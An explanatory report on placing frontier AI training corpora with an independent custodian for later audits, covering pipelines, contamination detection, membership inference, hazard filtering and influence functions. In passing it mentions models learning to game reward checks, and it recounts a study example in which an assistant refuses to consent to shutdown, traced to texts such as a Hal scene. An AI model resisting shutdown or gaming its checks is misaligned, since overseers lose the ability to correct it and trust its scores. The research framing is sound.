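# Preserving the training data of frontier AI models under independent custody for later safety audits

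## What is in a training corpus, and what would have to be kept?

A training corpus is all the data that a developer uses to train an AI model. Training starts with web pages, books, computer code, pictures and video, and later adds worked examples, human ratings and practice tasks. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, rarely let outsiders examine this data, and no general rule is known to require them to keep it for auditors. One proposed remedy is independent custody. The developer would place the corpus with a custodian, an independent body that holds the data, or the keys to it, and controls access. The deposit is all the data, code and records that the developer hands over for one model. An auditor is an outside party with authority to test claims about the model or investigate its behaviour. Auditors would normally work in an enclave, a controlled environment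 where approved people can analyse data but cannot take it away.

A corpus custodian would have to keep the training data in a state that auditors who had never seen it could work with years later, and then let them into the enclave to examine it. This differs from publication because nobody outside the enclave would read the corpus. It resembles commercial software escrow, in which a supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. But unlike the escrow agent, whose role is to keep the customer's business running, the custodian would not hand anything over.

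Keeping the data for years matters because a problem may surface long after release. Suppose that two years after a model's release, pharmacists notice that it recommends dangerous doses of one drug. An investigator would want to know whether the model learned the wrong dose from a bad web page, whether somebody planted the error, or whether later training rewarded confident answers over correct ones. By then the developer has trained several successors, and the people who built the old data pipeline may have left. The cause can be hard to find even soon after release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company's best guess was that several changes, including new uses of user feedback and fresher data, had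 each looked beneficial alone but together caused the flattery.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Many developers end pretraining with smaller, more selective datasets. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, followed by 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model on long documents. Olmo 3 is a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, far smaller than a frontier model. The institute released the data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies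 of the weights saved during training), so Olmo 3 provides the best available view of how a corpus is assembled.

Fine-tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains it on example requests paired with good answers. The developer then uses preference data, in which a human rater or another model has marked the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, the model makes the attempts, and the training program makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned high scores.

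Some of the data at these stages is generated by other models. The Olmo 3 team's 100-billion-token mix includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes training seven specialist "teacher" models and using them to train the released model. An auditor who traces an unusual behavior back through such a pipeline may arrive at a teacher model, and can't trace it further unless someone kept that model's weights.

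### One document's path

Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web, may have captured the same forum post several times. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 of Common Crawl's releases, which held 252.6 billion documents. Their software removed the page markup. Filters then removed spam, documents from blocklisted addresses, documents of extreme length, documents full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents.

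Deduplication came next, in three passes. The first removed exact copies, cutting the pool to 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-copies, such as the same post on another site under a different header, and kept whichever version Common Crawl had captured most recently. The version kept may therefore be a copy from an unrelated site rather than the original. The third cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from the remaining documents, which removed 14 percent of the text. After the three passes, 9.7 billion documents remained.

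Mixing determines how much of this the model sees. Classifiers sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team trained many tiny trial models on different blends to find good proportions. In one of the team's examples, the worst 40 percent of a topic is left out and the best 5 percent appears seven times. The final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those that went in. The score that a small classifier gave the tap post largely determined whether it was included and how many times.

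A tokeniser then converts the text into numbered tokens. Tokenisers differ, and the one for Motif 3 treats "of the" as a single token. Software packs the tokens into sequences of fixed length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes packing documents from different sources together to cut off as few as possible. Finally, developers plan the order in which the data is used for training. Motif Technologies started with 19 datasets, ended with 57, and recalculated their shares at every training step. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes three phases. The last makes up 5 percent of the total and consists of curated technical prose, proofs, competition mathematics and reference documentation.

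If only the raw crawl survives, the auditor can show that the post existed, but not whether the model was trained on it, which copy was used, how many times, or how early in training. Those details depended on code, classifiers and random draws that were not kept. If only the final token sequences survive, the auditor can find the post but may have no address or date for it, and cannot see what the filters removed. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) note in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, that datasets often carry metadata that is not used in training but is essential for establishing a source.

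The Olmo 3 team is unusually open about its training data, but even its record is slightly imperfect. The team describes its published mixes as "reconstructions" of what the training run sampled, and counts any document that contributed at least one token as included, so the model may have seen only part of a document in the release.

### How much data this is

Text takes up little storage space. OpenMined (2025), in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, calculates that the corpus behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5 takes up 90 terabytes (TB), based on 18 trillion tokens at about 5 bytes each. Five bytes per token is slightly high. Motif Technologies measured five tokenisers and found between 4.5 and 5.7 bytes per token for English, but only 3.6 to 4.1 for code and 3.3 to 4.2 for Chinese. The Olmo 3 web pool, at 36.5 trillion bytes and 8.14 trillion tokens, averages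 about 4.5 bytes per token.

Corpora have grown since. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, or 132 to 165 TB at 4 to 5 bytes per token. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, though the increase from 18 trillion to 33 trillion tokens was well below that rate.

The discarded material is much larger than what remains. The surviving Olmo 3 web documents average about 3.8 kilobytes. If the rejected ones were of similar length, the text of all 252.6 billion documents would total about 950 TB, 26 times the size of the deduplicated pool.

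Images and video can take up much more space than text. A single 200-kilobyte image occupies as much space as 40,000 tokens of text, and a billion of them fill 200 TB. Video at a modest 5 megabits per second takes 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so ten million hours would need 22.5 petabytes, 250 times as much as the Qwen2.5 text. Keeping a list of links instead would save space but would not reliably preserve the data. *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* (Tonkin and Tourte, 2024) describes this problem with social-media datasets that researchers share as lists of message numbers. People delete their accounts or make them private, so every copy of the dataset comes out slightly different.

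### Why reinforcement learning leaves no fixed corpus

The model produces most reinforcement-learning data during training, whereas pretraining text exists beforehand. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described training recipe, describes the usual setup. A program called the environment takes in a task, lets the model write text and use tools such as code execution or web search, and returns the full sequence of tokens with a reward and a signal that the attempt has ended. The reward comes from fixed rules or from a second language model acting as judge. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system for programming tasks, in which each attempt runs in its own isolated container.

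*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a small case, in which a model is trained to plan a robot's actions. In each round, the weights stay fixed while the model tries 64 tasks six times each, for 384 attempts. The training program then updates the weights, so the next round's attempts come from a slightly different model. If all six attempts at a task earn the same reward, none of them is used for training. Six rounds yielded 2,304 attempts, from which the team selected 26,052 individual responses for training.

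An auditor who wanted to regenerate those responses would need the weights from the start of every round, the environment, the reward code and the random seeds. For tasks that involve web search, the auditor would also need the web as it stood that week. Even then, the responses would probably differ from the originals, since reinforcement learning varies more between runs than other methods do, as Tonkin and Tourte report. It is safer to keep the transcripts as well, and they should be stored as tokens. *Rufus-Air* stores the exact tokens that the model sampled and avoids converting them to text and back, because this kind of training depends on them.

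Discarded tasks are also worth keeping. *WEFT* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, started from 5,000 machine-written tasks, each with a program to check the result. The team had a model attempt every task 16 times, compared the checking program's scores with a language-model judge's, and kept the 1,954 tasks on which the scores were consistent. If an auditor suspects that a model learned to game its checks, the other 3,046 tasks are useful evidence of what the developer knew about faulty checks.

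### What a usable deposit contains

| Item | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Token sequences as trained on, with the tokeniser | Whether the model saw a text, and in what form |
| Order, mixture weights and repeat counts | When the model saw it, and how often |
| Raw sources with addresses, dates and licences | Where the text came from and on what terms |
| Filter and deduplication code, with the classifiers | Why one document survived and another did not |
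| Rejected data | What the developer removed, and whether the filters worked as described |
| Worked examples and human preference data, with the instructions to raters | Which kinds of answer the developer encouraged |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks, environments, reward code, judge models and transcripts | What earned a reward, and what the model did to get it |
| Checkpoints and any teacher models | When a behaviour first appeared |
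| Training code, settings and logs | How to repeat part of the run |

The instructions to raters are easy to forget, but Ezell and colleagues use them as their example of a cause that only inside information could reveal. Skewed instructions produce skewed ratings, and no one could tell why from the ratings alone.

Rejected data is the most awkward item to keep, both because of its size and because some of it is private. When the Olmo 3 team prepared its collection of academic PDFs, it removed 4.9 percent of them, nearly eight million documents, because they contained personal information and were of a kind never meant for the public, such as bank statements. A custodian that kept every reject would be storing the private documents the filter was meant to remove. A developer could instead deposit a random sample of the rejects and, for each of the others, a fingerprint and the reason for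 its removal. Auditors could then test the filter's general accuracy, but they could not read a particular document outside the sample unless they obtained a copy elsewhere.

### What investigators ask for, and what developers keep

Research on investigating AI failures has only recently begun to address training data. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each new model version, with information about the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update. They ask for records about the data rather than the data itself, and their advice on storage is mostly about logs of what an AI agent did.

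Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, go further and advise investigators who have full access to fingerprint and sign the datasets as well as the weights, and to record where both came from. They also rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly each disappears, from the contents of a processor's memory, which go first, to training data and its history, which go last. They consider training data the most stable evidence and often the most informative about tampering or origin, but also often the hardest to obtain, because it stays with the developer. In an invented case, a financial assistant starts pushing clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can say with high confidence that tampered fine-tuning examples caused the behaviour. The firm that deployed the assistant reaches medium confidence from its own logs, and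 the regulator, with only the model's outputs, cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. The two researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their procedure across a body of real investigations. Their ranking is also based on natural decay, but a developer can delete a stored corpus in an afternoon.

Staeves and colleagues built their catalogue by comparing 20 earlier accounts of how organisations develop AI systems. It covers raw, partly prepared and finished data, the processing pipelines, traces of labelling work, checkpoints, and training settings and measurements. The catalogue lists what an investigator might find, but it does not require anyone to keep it. Acting early matters because, as Tonkin and Tourte note, it can be extremely difficult to establish afterwards whether people consented to the use of their data, or what its legal status was.

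Developers' public statements on retention mostly concern users' conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. These policies and agreements do not govern training corpora. Perhaps the best-known remark about training data comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Tonkin and Tourte recount that when a Wall Street Journal reporter asked her whether the company had trained its video generator Sora on material from sites such as YouTube and Instagram, she said she was "actually not sure about that."

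Smaller developers disclose more about their training data. Motif Technologies names the public Nvidia datasets that, after some further filtering, supply about 70 percent of its corpus, and states that its list is incomplete. It collected or processed most of the rest itself, so deleting that data could make several trillion tokens unrecoverable. *Think Twice* comes closest to what a custodian would want to receive. Its models were trained on a sealed release of 806 files, totaling about 805 billion tokens, with a cryptographic fingerprint for the data and a stated order of use. At 5 bytes per token, the release is roughly 4 TB, a small fraction of a frontier corpus, but the same record-keeping would work for a larger one.

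## Can an auditor check what a model was trained on?

An auditor's simplest use of a deposit is to check whether the corpus contained a particular test, a named document or material on a hazardous subject. At present developers answer such questions themselves, and they can get them wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. A correction of 24 November 2025 states that the training data had also included the public test questions. Outsiders could not check either statement against the data. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores from a semi-private set on which it had not trained.

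Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, inflates scores because a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. This matters for safety because developers use test scores to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that tracking progress in autonomous programming is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that test partly because every frontier model it examined had been trained on some of the tasks. An inflated score on a test of dangerous skills leads to unnecessary caution, but on a test of honesty or of refusing harmful requests, it may lead a developer to release a model that behaves well only on questions from its training data.

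### Searching the corpus

The search starts by normalising the test and the corpus, usually by converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation, so that trivial differences do not hide a match. Software then splits each test question into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words or characters, looks each one up in an index of the corpus, and labels the question according to the share it finds. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use runs of 50 characters. They label a question clean if less than 20 percent of its runs appear in the corpus, dirty if at least 80 percent do, and suspicious otherwise. They do not normalise the text, so they can miss a match when the capitalisation differs.

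One example is the question "A farmer has seventeen sheep and sells nine of them. How many sheep are left on the farm?" It has 18 words and therefore 14 runs of five words, a length chosen to keep the example short. Here are the results that four texts in a corpus would give.

| Text in the corpus | Runs found | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer has seventeen sheep and sells nine of them. How many sheep are left on his farm? | 12 of 14 | 86% | Dirty |
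| A farmer has twenty sheep and sells six of them. How many sheep are left on the farm? | 6 of 14 | 43% | Suspicious |
| There were seventeen sheep in the field until the farmer sold nine. How many remain? | 0 of 14 | 0% | Clean |
| Un fermier a dix-sept moutons et en vend neuf. Combien lui en reste-t-il ? | 0 of 14 | 0% | Clean |

Any of the four texts could help a model answer the question, but the search misses the paraphrase and the translation entirely. The text with new numbers is typical of synthetic data, in which a model rewrites existing problems. The search would not flag a slightly freer rewrite.

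Finally, the auditor scores the model again without the dirty questions. Suppose the model answered 820 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 190 of the 200 that the search marked as dirty. It got 630 of the other 800 right, so its score falls from 82 to about 79 percent. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since the questions that circulate most widely may also be the easiest. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant some test questions in the training data at known rates and use them to estimate how much exposure raises a score. In simulations, their better corrections came closer to the true score than the uncorrected score did. A custodian could hold the list of planted questions.

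Reading a whole corpus for every query would be far too slow, so an auditor would search an index instead. Infini-gram mini sorts every position in the text by the characters that follow it, which groups all occurrences of a phrase together, and compresses the result. Its index takes up 44 percent as much space as the text, while earlier indexes took up 2 to 29 times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB of web text in 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors, and calculate that 75 such machines would have needed 19 hours. At the same rate, 75 machines could index DeepSeek-V4's training text in two to three days. Counting the occurrences of a short phrase takes less than half a second, and counting those of a 1,000-character passage takes up to 25 seconds. Anyone who has the index can rebuild the text from it, so a custodian would have to guard the index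 as closely as the text.

Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks, or standard tests, against several collections of web text. In DCLM-baseline, a 17 TB collection for training language models, they found matches for 28 percent of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 33 percent of those from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. For 83 percent of the test entries with matches in that collection, the right answer appeared along with the question. The reading test SQuAD had the highest rate, 40 percent, but this is less worrying because the matches were with the Wikipedia passages that the test asks about. Newer tests also leak into web text over time. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was absent from DCLM-baseline, but three of its 30 problems appeared in a web crawl from January 2025.

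These rates describe the text that developers draw on, before they do any filtering for test questions. *FLUX* (2026) describes screening 62 million documents against nine benchmarks and removing 243, of which 117 matched 322 MMLU questions between them. An auditor should therefore count the affected questions, since the share of affected documents will nearly always be tiny.

### Rewritten questions

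Developers' filters also mostly match strings, so they miss cases like those in the table's last two rows. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates, training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They converted each passage of the open Olmo 3 data into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selected the passages closest to each test question. A language model then judged which of these were true duplicates.

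Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. But Xu and colleagues, who used exact matching, found no more than 1.4 percent of MBPP contaminated in any collection for which they give a rate. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the decontamination methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described, none removed more than 6.5 percent of the semantic duplicates.

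Some of this is arguably not contamination. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any programming course might include, and a model that has learned to do it may simply have learned to program. To address this objection, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. At the rate of duplication they estimate for real corpora, 4 examples in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, which suggests that the model got better at the test without getting better at the skill it is meant to measure. This evidence is weakest for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on the related benchmark used as its control.

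Searching by meaning takes a lot of computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues covered all of the fine-tuning data but only 1 percent of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and embedding them took two days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, embedding 150 terabytes would take about 9,000 processor-days. An auditor would probably do as they did and search all of the fine-tuning data and a sample of the rest.

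Researchers found at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores, word for word in one of the reinforcement-learning datasets. The team has since corrected the error. Nobody outside the team could have checked for this overlap if the training data had been closed.

### What the model reveals on its own

Without the corpus, an auditor has to infer its contents from the model, most directly by getting the model to reproduce training text. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to get three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to reproduce them. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the line numbers, when given only a task's identifier. Such a match is strong evidence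 that the text was in the training data, but a model's failure to reproduce a text is only weak evidence that the text was absent.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect that a model was trained on a whole benchmark without getting the model to recite any of it. Most benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. If a model assigns the published order a reliably higher probability than random shuffles, the file must have been in its training data. The auditor can set the rate of false alarms in advance, which is rare among such methods. Oren and colleagues planted benchmarks in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Those that appeared ten times or more gave results that would occur by chance less than once in ten billion trials. Detection became reliable at around four copies, and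 the method did not detect the benchmarks that appeared once. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across languages, applied the method to several open models and found signs of contamination in all but one. The method needs the model's token probabilities and a word-for-word copy of the file. Deduplication can reduce a benchmark to a single copy in the training data, which the method cannot detect.

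Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular document. Training on a text makes the model assign it a slightly higher probability, so the investigator compares that probability with the ones assigned by reference models that were not trained on the text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, of up to a billion parameters, to test one of the best-known attacks under favorable conditions. They measured how often the attack ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it, where guessing would score 50 percent. Under ordinary training conditions, the attack always scored below 70 percent, and it scored 55 percent on the largest model.

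Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs, inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the training data, and repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same data apart from the insertions and was a better reference than any real investigator could have. Even with this reference, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of absent documents, the basic attack caught only 3.8 percent of the documents that the model had seen once. If an investigator tested 1,000 documents, of which 100 were in the corpus, the attack would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. More refined scoring, with a separate threshold for each type of source,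 raised the detection rate to 31 percent.

Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of showing that the model had trained on the inserted half. A newspaper with thousands of articles could therefore get good evidence if it also had a close reference model and similar articles that the model had certainly not seen. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the published checkpoint from before the final stage, but only 14 when it was a model trained on the same data in a different order. Only someone with the corpus and the training code can train the second kind of reference, so the best membership tests also depend on a deposit.

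Fine-tuning data is easier to detect, at least for open models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the model from before fine-tuning as its reference, which works well when the developer has published that model. Near-copies complicate detection at every stage of training. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text absent from the corpus may overlap heavily with texts in it. An auditor with an index of the corpus can read the overlapping documents and judge the match, whereas membership inference gives only a score.

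### Claims that hazardous material was removed

Developers also make claims about what their data lacked. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that any skill the model shows at cyber tasks probably comes from its general abilities and not from targeted training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several frontier developers mentioned removing harmful material from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how they did it or how they measured success.

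O'Brien and colleagues tested whether such filtering works, using relatively harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a bioweapon. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, and software flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, a milder filter also used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

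The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and far worse on the biology questions. They also resisted learning the missing material when the team fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of that kind of text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which train a finished model to suppress what it has learned, typically failed within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and filtering seems to do little against bad tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts. The models were also small by frontier standards.

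To confirm a filtering claim at a frontier developer, an auditor would need the raw data, the filter's code and term list, the classifier with its threshold, and the token sequences from every stage of training. Later stages matter because a teacher model that has learned the hazardous material can reintroduce it through synthetic examples. By rerunning the filter and comparing the result with the training data, the auditor can establish whether the developer used it as described. To check whether the filter caught enough, the auditor could run an independent classifier over the whole corpus and read the documents it ranks as most hazardous. This would be more efficient than reading documents at random. If 24,453 hazardous documents remained among Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents, they would make up about eight in every million, and an auditor would have to read about 386,000 random documents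 for a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

The removed documents are also worth checking, but collecting them creates a hazard, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release theirs. A custodian could answer queries about such a collection without showing it to anyone, and OpenMined and EleutherAI have already held a trial of outside queries. All of these checks assume that the deposited corpus is complete, which needs separate proof. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The two highest levels, which depend least on trusting the company, are not yet feasible.

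An auditor who has the weights but not the corpus can get some evidence by trying to teach the model the subject that was reportedly filtered out. One such attack, by O'Brien and colleagues, took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If the model relearns the subject almost at once, the knowledge was probably there but suppressed. Slow progress suggests that the model never learned much about it, which supports the claim of filtering. However, the test cannot identify which documents were missing, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

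### Freshly written tests

Developers can reply that an auditor can get a trustworthy score without the corpus by writing new questions and keeping them private, since no model can have trained on a question that did not exist when it was trained. OpenAI recommends this and gives the example of GDPval, a test whose tasks professionals write in private. This is usually the better way to measure what a current model can do. It also avoids the hardest part of searching a corpus, which is finding every paraphrase of an old question.

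However, tests are expensive to write and become less useful with use. The benchmark from which O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions cost more than $200,000 to make, together with its companion datasets. Each time a private test is run on a model hosted on the developer's servers, the developer also receives the questions. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which draws on both public and private code. OpenAI later reported that scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and it has since examined that test too. Much of the rise may be real progress, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the scores alone.

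Writing new questions in an old format also gives less protection against inflated scores than it seems to. In the MuSR experiment, training a model on rewritten versions of half the questions raised its scores on the unseen half just as much. Scores on a new test of the same type would have been inflated too, even though none of its questions had leaked. To rule this out, an auditor has to change the format as well or search the training corpus for material in a similar format.

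An auditor can learn little about training data from new tests of the model. In the case of the dangerous drug doses, the auditor can ask more questions to find out how often the model makes the mistake and for which patients, but the answers cannot show whether the wrong dose was in the training data or, if it was, on which page.

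## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its training data?

With an index of the corpus, an auditor could search for the drug's name and the dangerous dose in seconds. Suppose the search finds 40 pages that give the wrong dose. The model may have learned it from one of those pages, from all of them together, or from none of them, if it confused the drug with another of a similar name. Data attribution methods estimate how the model's answer would change if particular examples were missing from its training. The surest test is to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the dangerous answer disappears. Retraining a frontier model for every suspicion would be too expensive, so an auditor would use searches and estimates to choose the few worth testing.

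### Finding matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an open model's answers with its entire training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, taking the longest match at each point. Many of these are ordinary phrases, so it keeps only the longer and rarer ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer. Like Infini-gram mini, it uses a sorted index. It takes about 4.5 seconds to process an average answer of 458 tokens.

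In one example, a model's answer dates the Space Needle to the 1962 World Fair, and the tool shows web pages with the same wording. An auditor could find the source of a false statement in the same way, if the model had copied it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer. Thousands of pages may mention the Space Needle's origin, and the model would probably produce the same sentence without the ten that the tool shows. In another example, a line of arithmetic from a correct answer to a competition problem also appears in the fine-tuning data. The model may have memorised the line, but anyone who solved the problem that way would write a very similar one.

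Word-for-word matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first far less often than a rival method did.

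### Estimating influence

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest model that anyone had studied this way had 300 million. The formula is:

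I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | One training example |
| θ | The trained model's weights |
| f(θ) | The behaviour under investigation, as a number, such as the probability of the dangerous dose |
| L(z, θ) | The loss, or how badly the model predicts the example |
| ∇ | The gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes |
| ᵀ | A sign that the lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up |
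| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change |
| I(z) | The influence: how fast the behaviour changes as the example counts for more in training |

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts the size of the push, since the weights move less where the change would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data. The gradient of f then converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour. To estimate the effect of removing an example from a set of N, the investigator multiplies its influence by −1/N.

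Suppose a model has a single weight and answers every question about the drug with the same number of milligrams. Four of its five training pages give a dose of 10 mg, and one bad page gives 60 mg. The loss on each page is half the squared difference between the model's answer and the page's dose, so training settles on the average, 20 mg. Here H and the gradient of f are both 1. The gradient of the loss on the bad page is 20 − 60, or −40, so the page's influence is +40. Multiplying by −1/5 gives a predicted fall of 8 mg if the page is removed, to 12 mg. Retraining on the four good pages would give 10 mg, so the predicted fall is in the right direction but a fifth too small. The formula works best when each example has only a small effect. With 99 good pages and one bad page, it predicts a fall of 0.495 mg, and the true fall is 0.5 mg.

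For a language model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats each layer separately. The formula also assumes that training has reached the single best set of weights, but developers stop earlier, and many sets may do equally well. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence estimates for neural networks had matched real retraining poorly, and they checked theirs against a substitute for retraining that keeps the model close to its trained state.

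In their best-known example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the assistant's answer but were about unrelated subjects, including bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. These two texts shared few words with the answer, so a word-for-word search would probably have missed them.

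The influence was also spread over many texts. Some mattered much more than others, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a handful of them. An auditor who asks for the page behind a behaviour may therefore get a list of thousands, each with a small influence. The method also scored a text near zero unless the words related to the question came before those related to the answer, so a page that gives the dose before the drug's name might not appear on the list. The team searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and left out fine-tuning, although the assistant whose answer they were explaining had been fine-tuned.

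### Checking the estimates

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. Most attribution methods therefore predict how a new model would behave on average, but an investigator usually wants to know about the particular model that gave a dangerous answer. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting weights, the order and every other random choice, so that only the training examples can change the result. The method then works backwards from the finished model through each training step. It recovers the weights and the batch of examples at that step, calculates how much each example contributed to the final behaviour, and adds up the contributions. This requires the order of the data, the settings and the training code, all of which a full deposit would contain.

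Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples, retraining the model each time and comparing the results with their predictions. With 1 percent of the data removed, the rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.96 for a small image classifier, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Existing methods reached about 0.25. For a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, and were noticeably worse at 20 percent.

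Each calculation covers one question about the model's behaviour but any number of suspect documents. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the result predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, so an auditor could compare the 40 pages singly and together. That matters when a false claim exists in many copies, since removing one of them may change almost nothing. However, each new question takes several times as much computation as the training run. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data has a small and predictable effect, and developers may have to alter their usual procedure to make it so. One remedy is to train normally for the first few hundred steps, but the method then cannot account for the data used in those steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced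 the underlying calculation, tested it only on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Nobody has shown this accuracy for the pretraining of a frontier model.

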